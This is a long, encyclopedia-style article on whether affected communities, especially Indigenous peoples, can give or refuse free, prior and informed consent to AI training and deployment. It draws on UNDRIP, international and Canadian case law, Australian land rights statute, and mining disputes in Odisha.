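# Consent from affected communities to AI training and deployment

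## Individual consent, collective consent and how AI affects communities

Consent from affected communities to AI training and deployment is the idea that a group of people should be able to permit, refuse or set conditions on the use of its shared data to build artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and the use of those systems where they can seriously change its members' lives. The nearest existing model is free, prior and informed consent (FPIC), from international law on Indigenous peoples. Under FPIC, a government seeks the agreement of the Indigenous people concerned before it approves a mine or moves a village, and that people gives or withholds its agreement through its own institutions. Since 2025 UN bodies and Indigenous organisations have asked for FPIC in AI as well. It is unclear whether FPIC can work for AI, because it developed around land, which is fixed in place, while data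 can be quickly copied to many places. Most of the communities that AI affects are also not Indigenous.

### Why one person's consent can fail a group

Consent makes an act permissible when it would otherwise wrong someone. A surgeon who cuts a person open without asking commits an assault, but if the patient agrees, the same operation is treatment. Consent must be voluntary, so a signature under threat is not valid. It must also be informed, meaning the patient knows what the surgeon intends and what may go wrong. It is specific, so agreeing to an appendix removal does not cover other procedures. The patient can also revoke it, at least until the operation is done. The European Union's data protection regulation sets similar conditions for companies that rely on a person's consent to use personal data.

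Individual consent presumes that what is at stake belongs to the person who agrees. For example, an elder who speaks a language with three hundred speakers might agree to record forty hours of stories for a technology company. If she understands the contract and receives a fair fee, her consent is valid. The company could then build a system that transcribes speech in the language and sell it to schools, a travel app and a police force that listens to telephone calls. This would affect the other 299 speakers, although nobody had asked them. Refusing would not have stopped the company, because it needed only one willing speaker.

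Asking all three hundred speakers individually does not solve this problem. If the company needs every signature, any one speaker can block the rest, and if it needs only some, someone has to decide how many and whose. Either way, the group needs a procedure, and a decision it reaches that way is collective consent. Defenders of collective consent sometimes overlook that it can restrict individuals. If the elder wants to share her own voice, a collective refusal would stop her.

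Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, holds its Māori-language recordings under a licence that the community governs and that prohibits use for surveillance or discrimination, as an official of the International Telecommunication Union told a United Nations panel in July 2026.

### The four words of FPIC

*Free, prior and informed consent* (2018), by the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, gives the most detailed UN guidance on what those words mean. The Expert Mechanism is a group of independent experts who advise the UN Human Rights Council.

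"Free" rules out coercion, intimidation and manipulation. The experts also say that the people should choose its own representatives, help to design the consultation, and not feel compelled to join or continue it. "Prior" means before any decision that lets a proposal go ahead, and preferably while the proposer is still designing it, with enough time for the people to decide in its own way. A company that settles the crucial details before it consults the people has consulted too late, even if construction has not started.

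For consent to be informed, a community must be told about the project's nature, size, pace, reversibility and scope, the reasons for it, the areas it will affect, the impact assessments, the compensation on offer and all potential harms. This information must be in a language and form the community understands. The community's institutions must also have the money and skills to judge technical material, which matters a good deal when the project involves machine learning.

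"Consent" is an explicit statement of agreement, normally in writing, and it must be more than a "yes" to a plan that others have already fixed. A people may withhold consent because the proposal is bad for them, because they distrust the whole exercise, or temporarily because the process was faulty. They must have the chance to consent to each relevant aspect of the project, rather than give one general signature at the start, and the parties should set times to review and renew that consent. How far a refusal binds a government is much disputed in law.

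Free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) shares most of its conditions with a patient's consent to surgery, but there are some differences. FPIC belongs to the people as a whole, and the Expert Mechanism says that individual members can neither hold nor exercise it. The "prior" condition is also stronger, because a patient agrees to an operation that the surgeon has already planned, whereas an Indigenous people should take part in the planning. FPIC may offer weaker rights of revocation, since reviews and renewals on agreed terms give a people less freedom to withdraw than a patient, who can cancel on the morning of the operation.

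### What the UN declaration requires

The main international text on FPIC is the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (UNDRIP), which the General Assembly of the United Nations (2007) adopted that September. Four of its articles are the most important for FPIC, and their wording differs in an important way.

Article 10 prohibits relocating an Indigenous people without its FPIC and an agreement on fair compensation. Article 29 requires states to ensure that nobody stores or disposes of hazardous materials on Indigenous land without FPIC. Articles 19 and 32 are less strict. They require states to consult and cooperate in good faith with the people's own representative institutions "in order to obtain" consent. Article 19 covers laws and administrative measures that may affect Indigenous peoples, and article 32 covers projects that affect their lands, territories and other resources,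 particularly mining and water projects. A government can read "in order to obtain" as requiring only that it try to get consent, while Indigenous advocates read it as requiring that it actually get consent. Courts and UN bodies have had to work out interpretations between these two.

None of these articles mentions data. Article 31 comes closest to describing what AI developers collect. It gives Indigenous peoples the right to control their cultural heritage, traditional knowledge, oral traditions, literatures and genetic resources, but it does not contain the phrase "free, prior and informed consent" (FPIC). Article 11 does use the phrase, but in the context of redress, which states owe for cultural, intellectual, religious and spiritual property taken without such consent. The duties in all these articles also fall on states, while private companies train most large models. Asking an AI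 company to obtain FPIC for training data therefore extends the text rather than simply applying it. The Expert Mechanism lends this extension some support by treating the situations in the declaration as a non-exhaustive list.

UNDRIP is also a resolution, which more than 140 states voted for but none had to ratify. A treaty binds the states that ratify it, and the binding treaty in this field is Convention 169 (1989) of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency. Its reach is limited. Albert Barume, the UN Special Rapporteur on the rights of Indigenous peoples, recounts in *Recognition of Indigenous Peoples* (2025) that no African state ratified it until the Central African Republic did so in 2010. In 2025 the UN Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues (2025), which advises the UN's Economic and Social Council, urged the remaining states to ratify the convention. The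 Global Indigenous Peoples Caucus (2025) asked for UNDRIP itself to become a convention.

The declaration may have legal force through older human rights treaties. The Expert Mechanism and Barume both hold that it creates no new rights, but spells out how the rights to self-determination and to freedom from racial discrimination, which those treaties already guarantee, apply to Indigenous peoples. If they are right, a state that ignores FPIC may be in breach of a treaty.

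### Who counts as Indigenous

UNDRIP does not define Indigenous peoples. International practice starts from self-identification, and under article 33 a people determines its own identity and membership. States may combine this with objective criteria. The two in ILO Convention 169 are descent from those who lived in a country or region when it was conquered or colonised or when its present borders were drawn, and the survival of some or all of the group's own social, economic, cultural and political institutions. Barume treats a history of dispossession and racial discrimination as central. The term does not simply mean "first to arrive". In Africa it mostly covers hunter-gatherers and pastoralists whose way of life others dismissed as backward, and in Asia it covers groups known as hill tribes, scheduled tribes or Adivasis.

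FPIC in its strict sense covers about 476 million people, or 6.2 per cent of the world's population, according to a United Nations (2026) article in *UN Chronicle*. It excludes everyone else, however seriously an AI system affects them. A town beside a data centre and the nurses in a hospital that brings in scheduling software are affected communities because their members share an interest that the technology can damage. But they may have no council, no customary law and nobody entitled to consent on their behalf.

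Barume objects to extending the Indigenous regime wholesale to "local communities". He argues that it is a remedy for a particular wrong, and that those who did not suffer the wrong have no claim to the remedy. He also has a practical worry, because Cameroon's human rights institution told him of a community forest scheme that covered both kinds of group but did nothing for the Indigenous one, whose neighbours dominated the management. This is a good argument against giving every group FPIC under that name. It is a much weaker argument against forms of collective consent that rest on other reasons, such as the right of people at work or in a city to a say over what governs them.

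### How developers make a model, and where it touches a community

Developers begin making a model by collecting text, photographs, recordings and other data, often with software that copies public websites in bulk. The model is a very large set of numbers, which training adjusts in many small steps. To train a language model, software feeds it a passage, the model predicts the next fragment of a word, and the software adjusts the numbers to make the right fragment slightly more likely. After training, the influence of any one story is spread across those numbers. The model may still reproduce some passages word for word, but it contains no separate file of the story that the storyteller's family could ask to have back.

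The next stage is adaptation, in which the developer or another firm trains the model further on a smaller set of examples so that it can follow instructions or transcribe Māori speech. The developer then releases the model, either through its own servers, where it can still cut off a user, or as a download, which nobody can recall. In deployment, a clinic, an employer or a police force uses the system on people. A different organisation may be responsible at each stage. A mining company usually has to come to the affected community in person, but the firm that collected the recordings may never learn what the police do with the resulting system, and the police may not know whose voices went into it.

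AI can affect communities through their data, its use on them, and their land and water. *International Day of the World's Indigenous Peoples 2025* (UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs, 2025) covers all three.

The Asia Indigenous Peoples Caucus' *EMRIP19* statement (2026) lists languages, oral histories, faces and cultural expressions among the things that others already scrape and compile without consent. The scope of this complaint depends on what counts as Indigenous data. *Derecho de los Pueblos Indígenas a los datos* (2025), a study by the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, includes any information, in any format, that is about Indigenous peoples, comes from them or could affect them. This definition is so wide that it would cover satellite images of a forest and might cover a supermarket's loyalty-card records. The Expert Mechanism concedes that the same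 rights cannot apply uniformly to every type of data, so a consent rule would need a narrower trigger than this definition.

An AI system can harm a community that contributed nothing to it. At the July 2026 panel, a speaker for the Global Alliance of National Human Rights Institutions (GANHRI) relayed concerns from Australia that police use live facial recognition and drones in areas with large Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander populations, and that places of detention use software to rate people's risk of escape or violence. Article 19 of UNDRIP plausibly applies when a government deploys such a system, since the deployment looks like an administrative measure that may affect Indigenous peoples. The article's wording does not cover deployment by a private firm.

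Being left out of training data can also harm communities. The ITU official told the same panel that up to four billion people may get unreliable or distorted results from AI in public services because the training data underrepresent their languages and cultures. The comparison with mining fails here. A community that refuses a mine keeps its land, but one that refuses to share its language may find that the speech recognition at its clinic does not understand its older members.

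The comparison holds best for land and water. Data centres, which house the computers that train and run models, need electricity, cooling water and minerals. UN DESA notes that Atacameño people in northern Chile are resisting the extraction of lithium and copper, which are used in AI hardware and other products. Discarded electronics can contain mercury and lead, and dumping them on Indigenous land would clearly fall under article 29. A data centre on Indigenous land is a project with a site, a permit and a people living there, so FPIC already covers it without being extended.

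### Who now asks for FPIC in AI

UN calls have become more demanding. In spring 2025, the UN Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues (2025) recommended that UN entities working on AI ensure the "meaningful inclusion" of Indigenous peoples in their processes, which would let Indigenous peoples participate but leave the decisions to those entities. By August, UN DESA was calling on companies and developers to ensure free, prior and informed consent whenever they use Indigenous peoples' data, knowledge or cultural heritage in AI systems, though it did so in a non-binding concept note for an online event.

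At the Permanent Forum's 2026 session, the emphasis was on the environment. Hindou Oumarou Ibrahim, a former chair of the forum and a member of the Mbororo people of Chad, had written a study of AI in environmental protection. She told the news site Mongabay (2026) that AI "becomes harmful when it is imposed without free, prior, and informed consent". In July, the Expert Mechanism held a dedicated panel on AI in Geneva. The Sámi Parliament in Norway, the Australian government, GANHRI and the chair all endorsed FPIC there, and the European Union backed the principle in a written statement. The Sámi representative wanted FPIC to apply throughout the life of an AI system. The *UN Chronicle* article that September, which gave its authors' views and not the UN's, similarly argued that consent should cover design, deployment, evaluation and revision.

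Governments and Indigenous representatives rarely agree this readily about a mine, perhaps partly because nobody has yet had to give anything up. In the United Nations transcript of the Geneva panel, none of the six invited speakers describes what should happen when a people refuses consent. Noelani Arista, a historian of Hawaiʻi at McGill University, came closest. She said there is little agreement even on what "data sovereignty" means, then asked, "Do we or anyone else on the planet have a right to refusal?"

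## What courts and UN bodies say free, prior and informed consent requires

Courts and UN bodies have interpreted free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) in disputes about logging, oil, water, conservation, wind power and nuclear waste. They broadly agree that a government must consult an Indigenous people before making a decision that could damage that people's land or culture. They disagree about when the government also needs consent. Some require it only if the damage would be severe, while UN experts now want it whenever a decision could harm a people's rights. None of the main judgments gives a people a general right to veto projects, and in Canada and Australia the government can get around even the strongest rights of refusal.

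The rulings carry different weight. Judgments of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights and the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights bind the states that lose. The UN Human Rights Committee, which hears complaints under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, and the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights issue findings that they cannot enforce. National courts can more easily get their orders obeyed, but they apply their own country's constitution and statutes, which may give little recognition to free, prior and informed consent.

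### Consent for projects with a major impact

The Saramaka are descendants of Africans who escaped slavery in Suriname and settled along the upper Suriname River. Between 1997 and 2004 the government granted companies logging and mining concessions in their territory without consulting them. It argued that the state owned the land and everything under it. In *Saramaka People v. Suriname* (2007), the Inter-American Court held that the right to property in the American Convention on Human Rights protected the Saramaka's collective ownership of their territory, even though they had no written title. The Saramaka were not Indigenous to Suriname, but the court gave them the same protection as Indigenous peoples because they were a tribal people with their own customs and a close relationship to the land.

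A right to property is not absolute, and the court accepted that Suriname could still grant concessions if these did not endanger the Saramaka's survival as a people. By this it meant that they could keep up their way of life on their land, which is more than staying alive. The court set three safeguards for any development or investment plan in the territory:

- The state must ensure that the Saramaka take part effectively in the decision, in line with their own customs.
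- They must receive a reasonable share of the benefits.
- Independent and technically capable experts, under the state's supervision, must assess the environmental and social impact before the state grants a concession.

The court added that the state must obtain the Saramaka's free, prior and informed consent for large-scale projects with a major impact on their territory. It relied on evidence from a UN rapporteur that such projects had deprived Indigenous peoples of their land, driven them from their homes and exhausted the resources they lived on. Consultation alone is not enough when a people faces losses on that scale. But the court did not define "large-scale" or "major", so a government that wants to avoid asking for consent has a reason to find that the impact is modest. This makes it very important that the impact assessment is independent.

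The African Commission adopted the same test in its *Endorois* decision, published in 2010. Kenya had removed the Endorois, a herding people, from the land around Lake Bogoria in the 1970s to make a game reserve. The Commission found that officials had presented the reserve to the Endorois as a settled decision, and that the Endorois could not read the documents and understood property very differently. It held that Kenya had violated their rights, including those to property and development. Kenya had to obtain their consent, according to their own customs, for any project with a major impact on their territory. This duty applied even though the reserve was created for conservation, so a worthy purpose does not remove it.

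In 2009 Kenya ordered the Ogiek, who traditionally live by hunting and gathering honey, out of the Mau Forest. It again relied on a worthy purpose, saying it was protecting a forest that supplies water to much of the country. In 2017 the African Court found that other settlers, government land allocations and logging had caused most of the damage to the forest, and that evicting the Ogiek was neither necessary nor proportionate. The court interpreted the right to property in the African Charter in light of UNDRIP, as the Inter-American Court has done with its own convention. Because it faulted Kenya for evicting people without effective consultation, it did not need to decide what would have followed if Kenya had consulted properly and the Ogiek had refused.

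### Who has to ask, and how early

About 1,200 Kichwa people live in Sarayaku, in the Ecuadorian Amazon. In 1996 Ecuador signed a contract that let a group of oil companies explore an area covering most of their territory. The lead company, Compañía General de Combustibles, offered US$60,000 for local projects, and the Sarayaku assembly turned it down. The company kept seeking agreement from individuals and neighbouring communities, and in 2002 and 2003 its crews cut lines through the forest and buried more than 1,400 kilograms of explosives for seismic testing.

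In *Sarayaku v. Ecuador* (2012), the Inter-American Court found that Ecuador had violated the Sarayaku people's rights to communal property, cultural identity and consultation, and had put their lives at risk by leaving explosives on their land. It held that the state cannot delegate its duty to consult to a private company, especially the one that wants the oil. Consultation must start in the first stages of planning and aim at an agreement. The court condemned attempts to divide the community, including bypassing its leaders to approach individual members.

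The *Sarayaku* judgment did not settle whether the assembly's refusal should have ended the project, because Ecuador had not consulted at all. Its account of who must consult is more useful for AI. A developer that buys recordings from a few willing speakers after the community's council has refused is acting much as the oil company did. However, the rule assumes that a state has signed a contract or issued a permit. A company usually needs neither to copy text from public websites, so there may be no official decision for the state to consult about.

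### Rulings that turn on harm to a culture

Ángela Poma Poma, an Aymara farmer in the highlands of Peru, raised alpacas and llamas on wetlands. The government diverted water to the coastal city of Tacna and drilled wells that dried out the wetlands, degrading 10,000 hectares of pasture and killing thousands of animals. In 2009 the UN Human Rights Committee found that Peru had violated article 27 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects the right of members of minorities to enjoy their culture together. Peru had neither consulted the community nor commissioned an independent study of the effects.

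The committee set a test for measures that substantially interfere with an economic activity of cultural importance. Members of the community must have taken part in the decision, and they must still be able to benefit from their traditional economy. The committee wrote that effective participation requires free, prior and informed consent, "not mere consultation". The measures must also be proportionate, so that they do not endanger the community's survival. On this reading, consent is necessary but may not be sufficient, since a measure could destroy the traditional economy even if the community had agreed to it.

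The Supreme Court of Norway relied on the same article in its *Fosen* judgment of October 2021. Norway had licensed two wind farms, Storheia and Roan, on the winter pastures of Sámi reindeer herders on the Fosen peninsula. A lower court had awarded the herders compensation, partly to pay for feeding their reindeer in enclosures during the winter. All eleven Supreme Court judges found the licences invalid because losing the pastures would substantially harm the herders' ability to practise their culture. They did not accept that the uncertain feeding scheme would prevent this harm.

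The court held that Norway could not simply weigh the herders' rights against society's interest in electricity. It accepted that a conflict with another fundamental right, such as the right to a healthy environment, might call for some balancing, but Norway could have built wind power elsewhere with less harm to the herders. The herders had opposed the wind farms in the licensing process, but the licences were unlawful because of the damage, not because the herders hadn't consented. A test based on damage protects a people even if its consent procedure was flawed or its leaders gave in to pressure, but it offers little to a people that objects to a project for reasons other than measurable harm. The turbines were already running when the court ruled, and they continued to run afterwards.

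### Canada: from consultation to consent, and back

Canadian courts have spent two decades deciding how far a refusal is binding. In *Haida Nation v. British Columbia* (2004), the province had renewed and transferred a company's licence to cut trees on Haida Gwaii, islands to which the Haida had claimed but not yet proved title. The Supreme Court of Canada held that the government must consult an Indigenous people when it knows, or ought to know, that they may have a right to the land and it is considering a step that might harm that right. They do not need to win a land claim first, because the forest might be cut down before they win.

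The duty to consult grows with the strength of the claim and the seriousness of the harm. At the low end, the government may only have to give notice, disclose information and discuss any issues raised in response. At the high end, it may have to give the people a formal role in the decision and explain in writing how their concerns affected it. But the court said the process "does not give Aboriginal groups a veto" while a claim remains unproven. It also held that the timber company had no duty to consult, because the duty arises from the honour of the Crown, meaning the Canadian government.

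Indigenous peoples in Canada have a stronger right to decide how land is used once they have proven title to it. *Tsilhqot'in Nation v. British Columbia* (2014) was the first case in which the Supreme Court declared Aboriginal title to a specific area, about 1,750 square kilometres of the province's interior. Anyone else who wants to use such land must obtain the title holders' consent. If the title holders refuse, the government can proceed only if it has consulted them properly, has a compelling and substantial public objective, and acts consistently with its duty towards them. It must go no further than the objective requires, and it cannot deprive future generations of the benefit of the land. If a project begins without consent and an Indigenous people later proves its title, the government may have to cancel the project.

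Neither judgment depended on UNDRIP. Canada passed a federal act on the declaration in 2021. According to the law firm BLG (2026), section 4 of the act is meant to affirm the declaration as a human rights instrument "with application in Canadian law" and to provide a framework for the government to implement it. The Supreme Court held in 2024 that the act had incorporated the declaration into Canada's positive law, but it was unclear what this changed for an official deciding on a permit.

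Canadian Nuclear Laboratories wants to build a disposal site for low-level radioactive waste at Chalk River, about 200 kilometres northwest of Ottawa, on land that the Kebaowek First Nation regards as its traditional territory. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission approved construction in January 2024, reasoning that it had no power to decide how UNDRIP should apply in Canada and had to follow the existing law on consultation. Kebaowek challenged the approval in court.

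In February 2025 Justice Julie Blackhawk of the Federal Court found for Kebaowek, relying partly on article 29(2) of UNDRIP, which covers hazardous materials. According to The Equity, a local newspaper, she ordered the company and the commission's staff to keep consulting in a way that "aligns with the principles articulated in the UNDRIP, including the FPIC standard", and to finish by 30 September 2026. But she did not give Kebaowek the power to stop the site. She read FPIC as a "right to a robust process" (Fasken, *The Federal Court Finds That FPIC Is Not a Veto*, 2025). OKT Law (2025) described this as deep consultation that takes account of the people's own laws.

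The ruling was a victory for Kebaowek, but it gave UNDRIP's wording a weaker meaning. Article 29 is one of the few articles that require consent outright. If even this article gives only a right to a process, no article in UNDRIP gives a right to refuse.

Kebaowek suspended the new consultation on 24 September 2026, saying it had not received enough money to develop its own legal framework for giving consent, a claim the commission denied (nuclear-news, *Canada*, 2026). On 16 October, the Federal Court of Appeal reversed Blackhawk's ruling and upheld the approval.

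*UNDRIP does not automatically prevail when inconsistent with Canadian law* (Mach, 2026) summarises Justice Wyman Webb's reasoning for a unanimous court. The 2021 act set up a framework for putting the articles of UNDRIP into effect but did not do so immediately. Where Canadian law and the declaration conflict, Parliament must resolve the conflict in consultation with Indigenous peoples. Until it does, the existing duty to consult applies, so the commission was right to apply it. Lara Koerner-Yeo, one of Kebaowek's lawyers, asked what incorporating the declaration into Canadian law can mean if it has no bearing on a decision like this one. She noted that the commission may still consider UNDRIP after the ruling but no longer has to.

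This ruling is hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's 2024 statement, and the Supreme Court may have to decide which reading is right. In November, the weekly digest of First Peoples Law (2026) reported that Kebaowek was turning to that court.

A related case is already before the Supreme Court of Canada. In British Columbia, prospectors could register a mineral claim online without anyone consulting the people whose land it covered. The Gitxaała Nation challenged this, and in December 2025 the province's Court of Appeal held that British Columbia's 2019 act on the declaration gave UNDRIP immediate legal effect and that the claims system was inconsistent with it. MiningWatch Canada's *Supreme Court of Canada Approves MiningWatch Intervention in Gitxaała Challenge* (2026) describes the system as a violation of "the requirement for consent", which is a little stronger than the wording of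 article 32, the article at issue. The judges also left the government to work out a remedy with Indigenous peoples, a point Webb used to support his conclusion.

The province has appealed, and the Supreme Court of Canada lists Kebaowek among the many participants in the case. The statute behind *Gitxaala* may not last much longer, because the newly elected BC Conservatives have promised to repeal it. First Nations leaders have asked the party to keep it, as First Peoples Law noted in October. A majority of legislators can repeal a right of consent that rests on an ordinary statute, and they could do the same to a statutory right to consent to AI.

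### The UN guidance of 2026

UN experts have read FPIC more broadly than the Canadian courts have. Their newest statement is *Orientações sobre o direito dos povos indígenas ao consentimento* (2026), guidance from the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, a panel of independent experts who report to the UN Human Rights Council. The Working Group issued it in English in June, and it also circulates in Portuguese. The guidance draws on contributions from more than a hundred governments, companies, Indigenous organisations and others. It is not binding, but unlike UNDRIP, it addresses companies directly.

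Its most important claim is that a government needs consent whenever its decision could adversely affect the rights of an Indigenous people. The experts accept that courts have found the duty to obtain consent especially clear where a project would have a major impact, but they deny that a government can ignore a refusal when the impact would be smaller. They read *Saramaka* and similar cases as setting minimum standards for particular facts.

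This is a doubtful reading of *Saramaka*. The Inter-American Court required the state "not only to consult" but also to obtain consent for large projects with a major impact, a distinction that would be pointless if every project needed consent. The findings of UN committees support the experts better. In 1997, the Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination called on states to make no decisions directly relating to Indigenous peoples' rights and interests without their informed consent. It later urged Canada to stop building a pipeline until the whole Secwepemc people had consented, but Canada completed it. In a mining case against Finland, the Committee on the Rights of the Child treated FPIC as a requirement of the children's rights treaty. States do not always accept such findings, so the guidance is better evidence of where UN bodies want the law to go than of what a court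 would enforce today.

The guidance distinguishes consultation, which is a procedure, from consent, which is its substance. A people can give consent, refuse it, attach conditions or withdraw it later. It can also decline to be consulted, for example if it suspects manipulation. It may ask for time and money to strengthen its institutions or write its own rules for giving consent. Kebaowek had asked for funding for a similar purpose before it suspended the talks at Chalk River.

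The experts write that FPIC does not give a people an unconditional right to block projects forever. A refusal applies to one proposal at one time, and the company may return with a different proposal that meets the people's objections. Whether it may return, and how soon, depends mainly on the people's wishes. Without this condition, a company could keep asking until the community was too tired to refuse. The risk could be greater in AI, where a developer may have a new model and a new request every few months, while a mining company needs years to redesign a mine.

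Under the guidance, companies have their own responsibility to make sure that someone has obtained consent, and that it continues, in any operation or contract they control. This fills part of the gap that *Haida* left when the court excused the timber company. For AI, this would mean that a developer could not simply buy a collection of recordings and assume that the seller had asked the community.

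### A statute with a real power of refusal

Aboriginal people's refusal to allow mining on their land has had legal force in Australia's Northern Territory for half a century. Edward Woodward, the judge whose inquiry led to the Aboriginal Land Rights (Northern Territory) Act 1976, thought that their land rights would not be real without the right to prevent mining. About half of the Territory is now Aboriginal land under the act.

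A company that wants to explore for minerals there needs the consent of the responsible minister and of the local Land Council, a public body that represents the traditional owners. Before consenting, the council must consult the traditional owners and satisfy itself that they understand the proposal and agree to it as a group. The owners decide by their traditional process if they have one for such matters, and otherwise by a process they adopt. If they refuse, a moratorium prevents the company from seeking consent again for that land for five years. This is close to what the UN guidance recommends, except that the statute sets the waiting period instead of the people.

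The power of refusal has two important limits. First, the Governor-General, acting on the government's advice, can override it by proclaiming that the national interest requires the exploration to go ahead. Second, since 1987, traditional owners who consent to exploration have not been able to refuse mining later. They can negotiate the terms of the mine, and an arbitrator can settle those terms if the talks fail. They must therefore make their one binding decision before exploration, when they know least about what the company will find and build.

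Elsewhere in Australia, the law gives most native title holders a weaker right to negotiate. If they and the company have not agreed after six months, a tribunal can decide whether the project goes ahead. An Indigenous group's power to refuse a mine may therefore depend on whether it lives in the Territory.

The Territory's act shows that a government can write a power of refusal into ordinary law without giving up all control over minerals. But that power depends on the company having to wait for a licence. Ore stays in the ground during a five-year moratorium, whereas a developer that has already copied a community's recordings could go on using them unless the law required it to stop. The timing problem is almost the same for AI. A community that lets researchers collect speech for a small trial might find that it has also agreed to a commercial product, unless the contract requires the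 developer to ask again.

### What would trigger the duty for AI

The *Saramaka* test presupposes that someone can assess a project's impact in advance. Some AI deployments would meet this condition. If a police force plans to use facial recognition in a particular town, experts can estimate how many people the cameras will scan and how often the system will misidentify them. The police can wait for these estimates before switching the system on.

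The major-impact test is a poor fit for training data. A single story or photograph contributes very little to a large model, and the damage may come only after a developer has combined millions of items and sold the result for uses nobody planned at the start. At each step, the developer could truthfully say that this act of copying had no major impact. A threshold applied to one project at a time would miss most of the harm.

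The Working Group's rule avoids this problem because it covers any decision that could adversely affect a people's rights. But combined with the UN Expert Mechanism's very wide definition of Indigenous data, it would require consent for nearly every large dataset. Developers would probably ignore such a rule or exclude Indigenous material, which would leave speakers of Indigenous languages with worse tools.

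*Haida* suggests a more practical approach because it scales the duty to consult to the strength of the claim and the seriousness of the possible harm. Published census figures might need only notice and a chance to object. Recordings of a ceremony, or a model that imitates the speech of elders, would require consent. The Canadian scale stops at deep consultation for unproven claims, so a rule for AI would have to add consent at the top. Someone other than the developer would also have to decide where each dataset falls on the scale.

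Article 27, which the Human Rights Committee applied in *Poma Poma*, also protects a minority's use of its own language, so a people might bring a claim if an AI system seriously damaged its language. It would have to show substantial harm, however, and livestock deaths are much easier to prove than a change in how children talk caused by synthetic speech. Most affected communities could not use article 27 anyway, because it protects ethnic, religious and linguistic minorities, not groups such as nurses whose hospital adopts scheduling software.

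### Consultation, consent and veto

The positions differ mainly in what happens after a people says no.

| Position | Effect of a refusal | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | The government must respond in good faith and may have to change the project, but it can still approve it. | Supreme Court of Canada in *Haida*, for unproven claims; Federal Court of Appeal in *Kebaowek*, for the commission's duty under current law |
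| Robust process aimed at consent | The people can go to court if the process was poor, but not simply because it refused. | Federal Court in *Kebaowek*, until the reversal |
| Consent with a justified override | The government must show a compelling public objective and limit the damage. | Supreme Court of Canada in *Tsilhqot'in*, for proven title |
| Consent for major impacts | The government cannot lawfully approve a large project that would have a major impact on the people's territory. | Inter-American Court in *Saramaka*; African Commission in *Endorois* |
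| Consent whenever rights are at risk | The present proposal cannot go ahead, but the company may be able to return with a better one. | UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights |
| Statutory veto with an override | Exploration stops for at least five years unless the government invokes the national interest. | Northern Territory land rights act |

Indigenous organisations generally want at least the power to stop the proposal put to them. At a UN forum in November 2025, the Indigenous Peoples Caucus criticised a draft mining standard that set out an FPIC process without affirming the right to say no. AIPP's *Closing Statement of the Indigenous Peoples Caucus* (2025) says, "FPIC without the power to withhold consent is not FPIC." Part of the argument is that a company has little reason to move the site or offer a fair share of the profits if it knows the government will eventually approve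 its project.

Governments that resist a veto have a serious argument, because a mine or power line may serve millions of people, and it seems wrong that a small group could block it for any reason or hold out for an enormous payment. This argument supports letting governments override a refusal under strict conditions, as in *Tsilhqot'in*, but it doesn't justify redefining consent as a process. A surgeon who explains an operation carefully, listens to the patient's objections and then operates anyway has not obtained consent. It would be more honest to say that the law sometimes permits a project without consent, and to make the government prove that a project meets the conditions.

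Much of the disagreement over the word "veto" comes from using it for both the power to stop one proposal and the power to rule out every future version as well. The UN guidance supports a power to stop the current proposal but rejects an unconditional power to block permanently. Opponents of FPIC often attack the permanent power, while the Caucus, on the plain wording of its statement, asks only for a power to refuse.

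An override also has to come from someone with the authority to make it. In Canada and the Northern Territory, that authority belongs to a government, which answers to voters and, in Canada, has to justify the override in court. A private developer that trains a model on a community's data despite the community's objections decides for itself whether overriding them is justified, and it does not have to show that any public interest requires the training.

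## What happened when mining and energy companies sought consent

For decades, communities have voted on mines, signed agreements about them and refused them, so there is a record of how consent procedures work in practice. In the cases below, a refusal stopped a mine only where a court or ministry enforced it. Elsewhere, officials consulted people after the mine opened, or accepted consent from people whose authority the community disputed. One agreement made it harder for the owners of a sacred site to object when they learned what would happen to it.

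### Twelve village votes at Niyamgiri

The Dongria Kondh live in the Niyamgiri hills of Odisha, in eastern India, and worship Niyam Raja, a deity of the hills. The mining group Vedanta wanted to mine the hilltops for bauxite, the ore of aluminium, and built a refinery nearby before it had permission to mine. India's environment ministry refused clearance in August 2010 after finding that the plans would violate forest law and the rights of the Dongria Kondh, according to Amnesty International's *India* (2013). Vedanta's partner, the state-owned Orissa Mining Corporation, challenged the refusal in the Supreme Court.

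On 18 April 2013 the court asked the gram sabhas, assemblies of all the adults in each village, whether the mine would harm the villagers' religious and other rights. The judgment, published by the legal database Indian Kanoon, holds that the minerals still belong to the state. Down To Earth's *Gram sabha to be consulted on Vedanta's mining project, says SC* reported that the court wanted the votes within three months, with a judicial officer present, and left the final decision on forest clearance to the environment ministry. The court also ordered companies and governments not to influence the meetings.

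The state government picked 12 of the 112 villages in the Niyamgiri hills to vote on Vedanta's proposed bauxite mine, on the grounds that only these lay in the mining zone, according to Business Today's *Tribals in Orissa's Niyamgiri hills reject Vedanta's bauxite mining project*. This excluded many people who shared the same hills and deity. All twelve villages rejected the mine in votes held between 18 July and 19 August 2013. The deity's main site is about 10 kilometres from the proposed mine, but the villagers claimed religious rights over the entire range, according to a report reprinted by Mines and Communities.

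The environment ministry had decided that a claim by even one village would be enough to reject the project, according to Sethi's *Doors may close on Vedanta*. The minister refused permission in January 2014, and *Environment Ministry rejects Vedanta's mining proposal in Niyamgiri* (Goswami and Mohanty, 2014) attributed the decision to the twelve votes. The Orissa Mining Corporation returned to the Supreme Court in 2016 to seek new votes, without success.

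Niyamgiri is the best evidence that a small community can stop a large mine by voting, but the ministry that made the final decision had refused the mine three years earlier. The votes supported what the ministry already wanted to do, rather than overruling a government determined to go ahead.

### The same company, ten years later

In 2023 Odisha auctioned the right to mine Sijimali, another bauxite hill in the same two districts, and Vedanta won. It plans to dig 9 million tonnes a year for 31 years, according to Mongabay India's *A bauxite mining project, contested consent and growing tensions* (2026). Villagers say they spoke against the mine at public hearings in October 2023. They then learned that their gram sabhas had approved it in December.

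The villagers obtained the records through freedom-of-information requests. They told two ministries that, according to the records, ten gram sabhas had met at the same time on the same day, with the same officials at each. A lawyer on an independent fact-finding team says the records contained signatures of people who had been dead for years and thumbprints from graduates who could sign their names. The National Law School of India University found that two of the villages had no inhabitants at the 2011 census. In August and September 2024, the villagers held their own assemblies, which unanimously rejected the mine.

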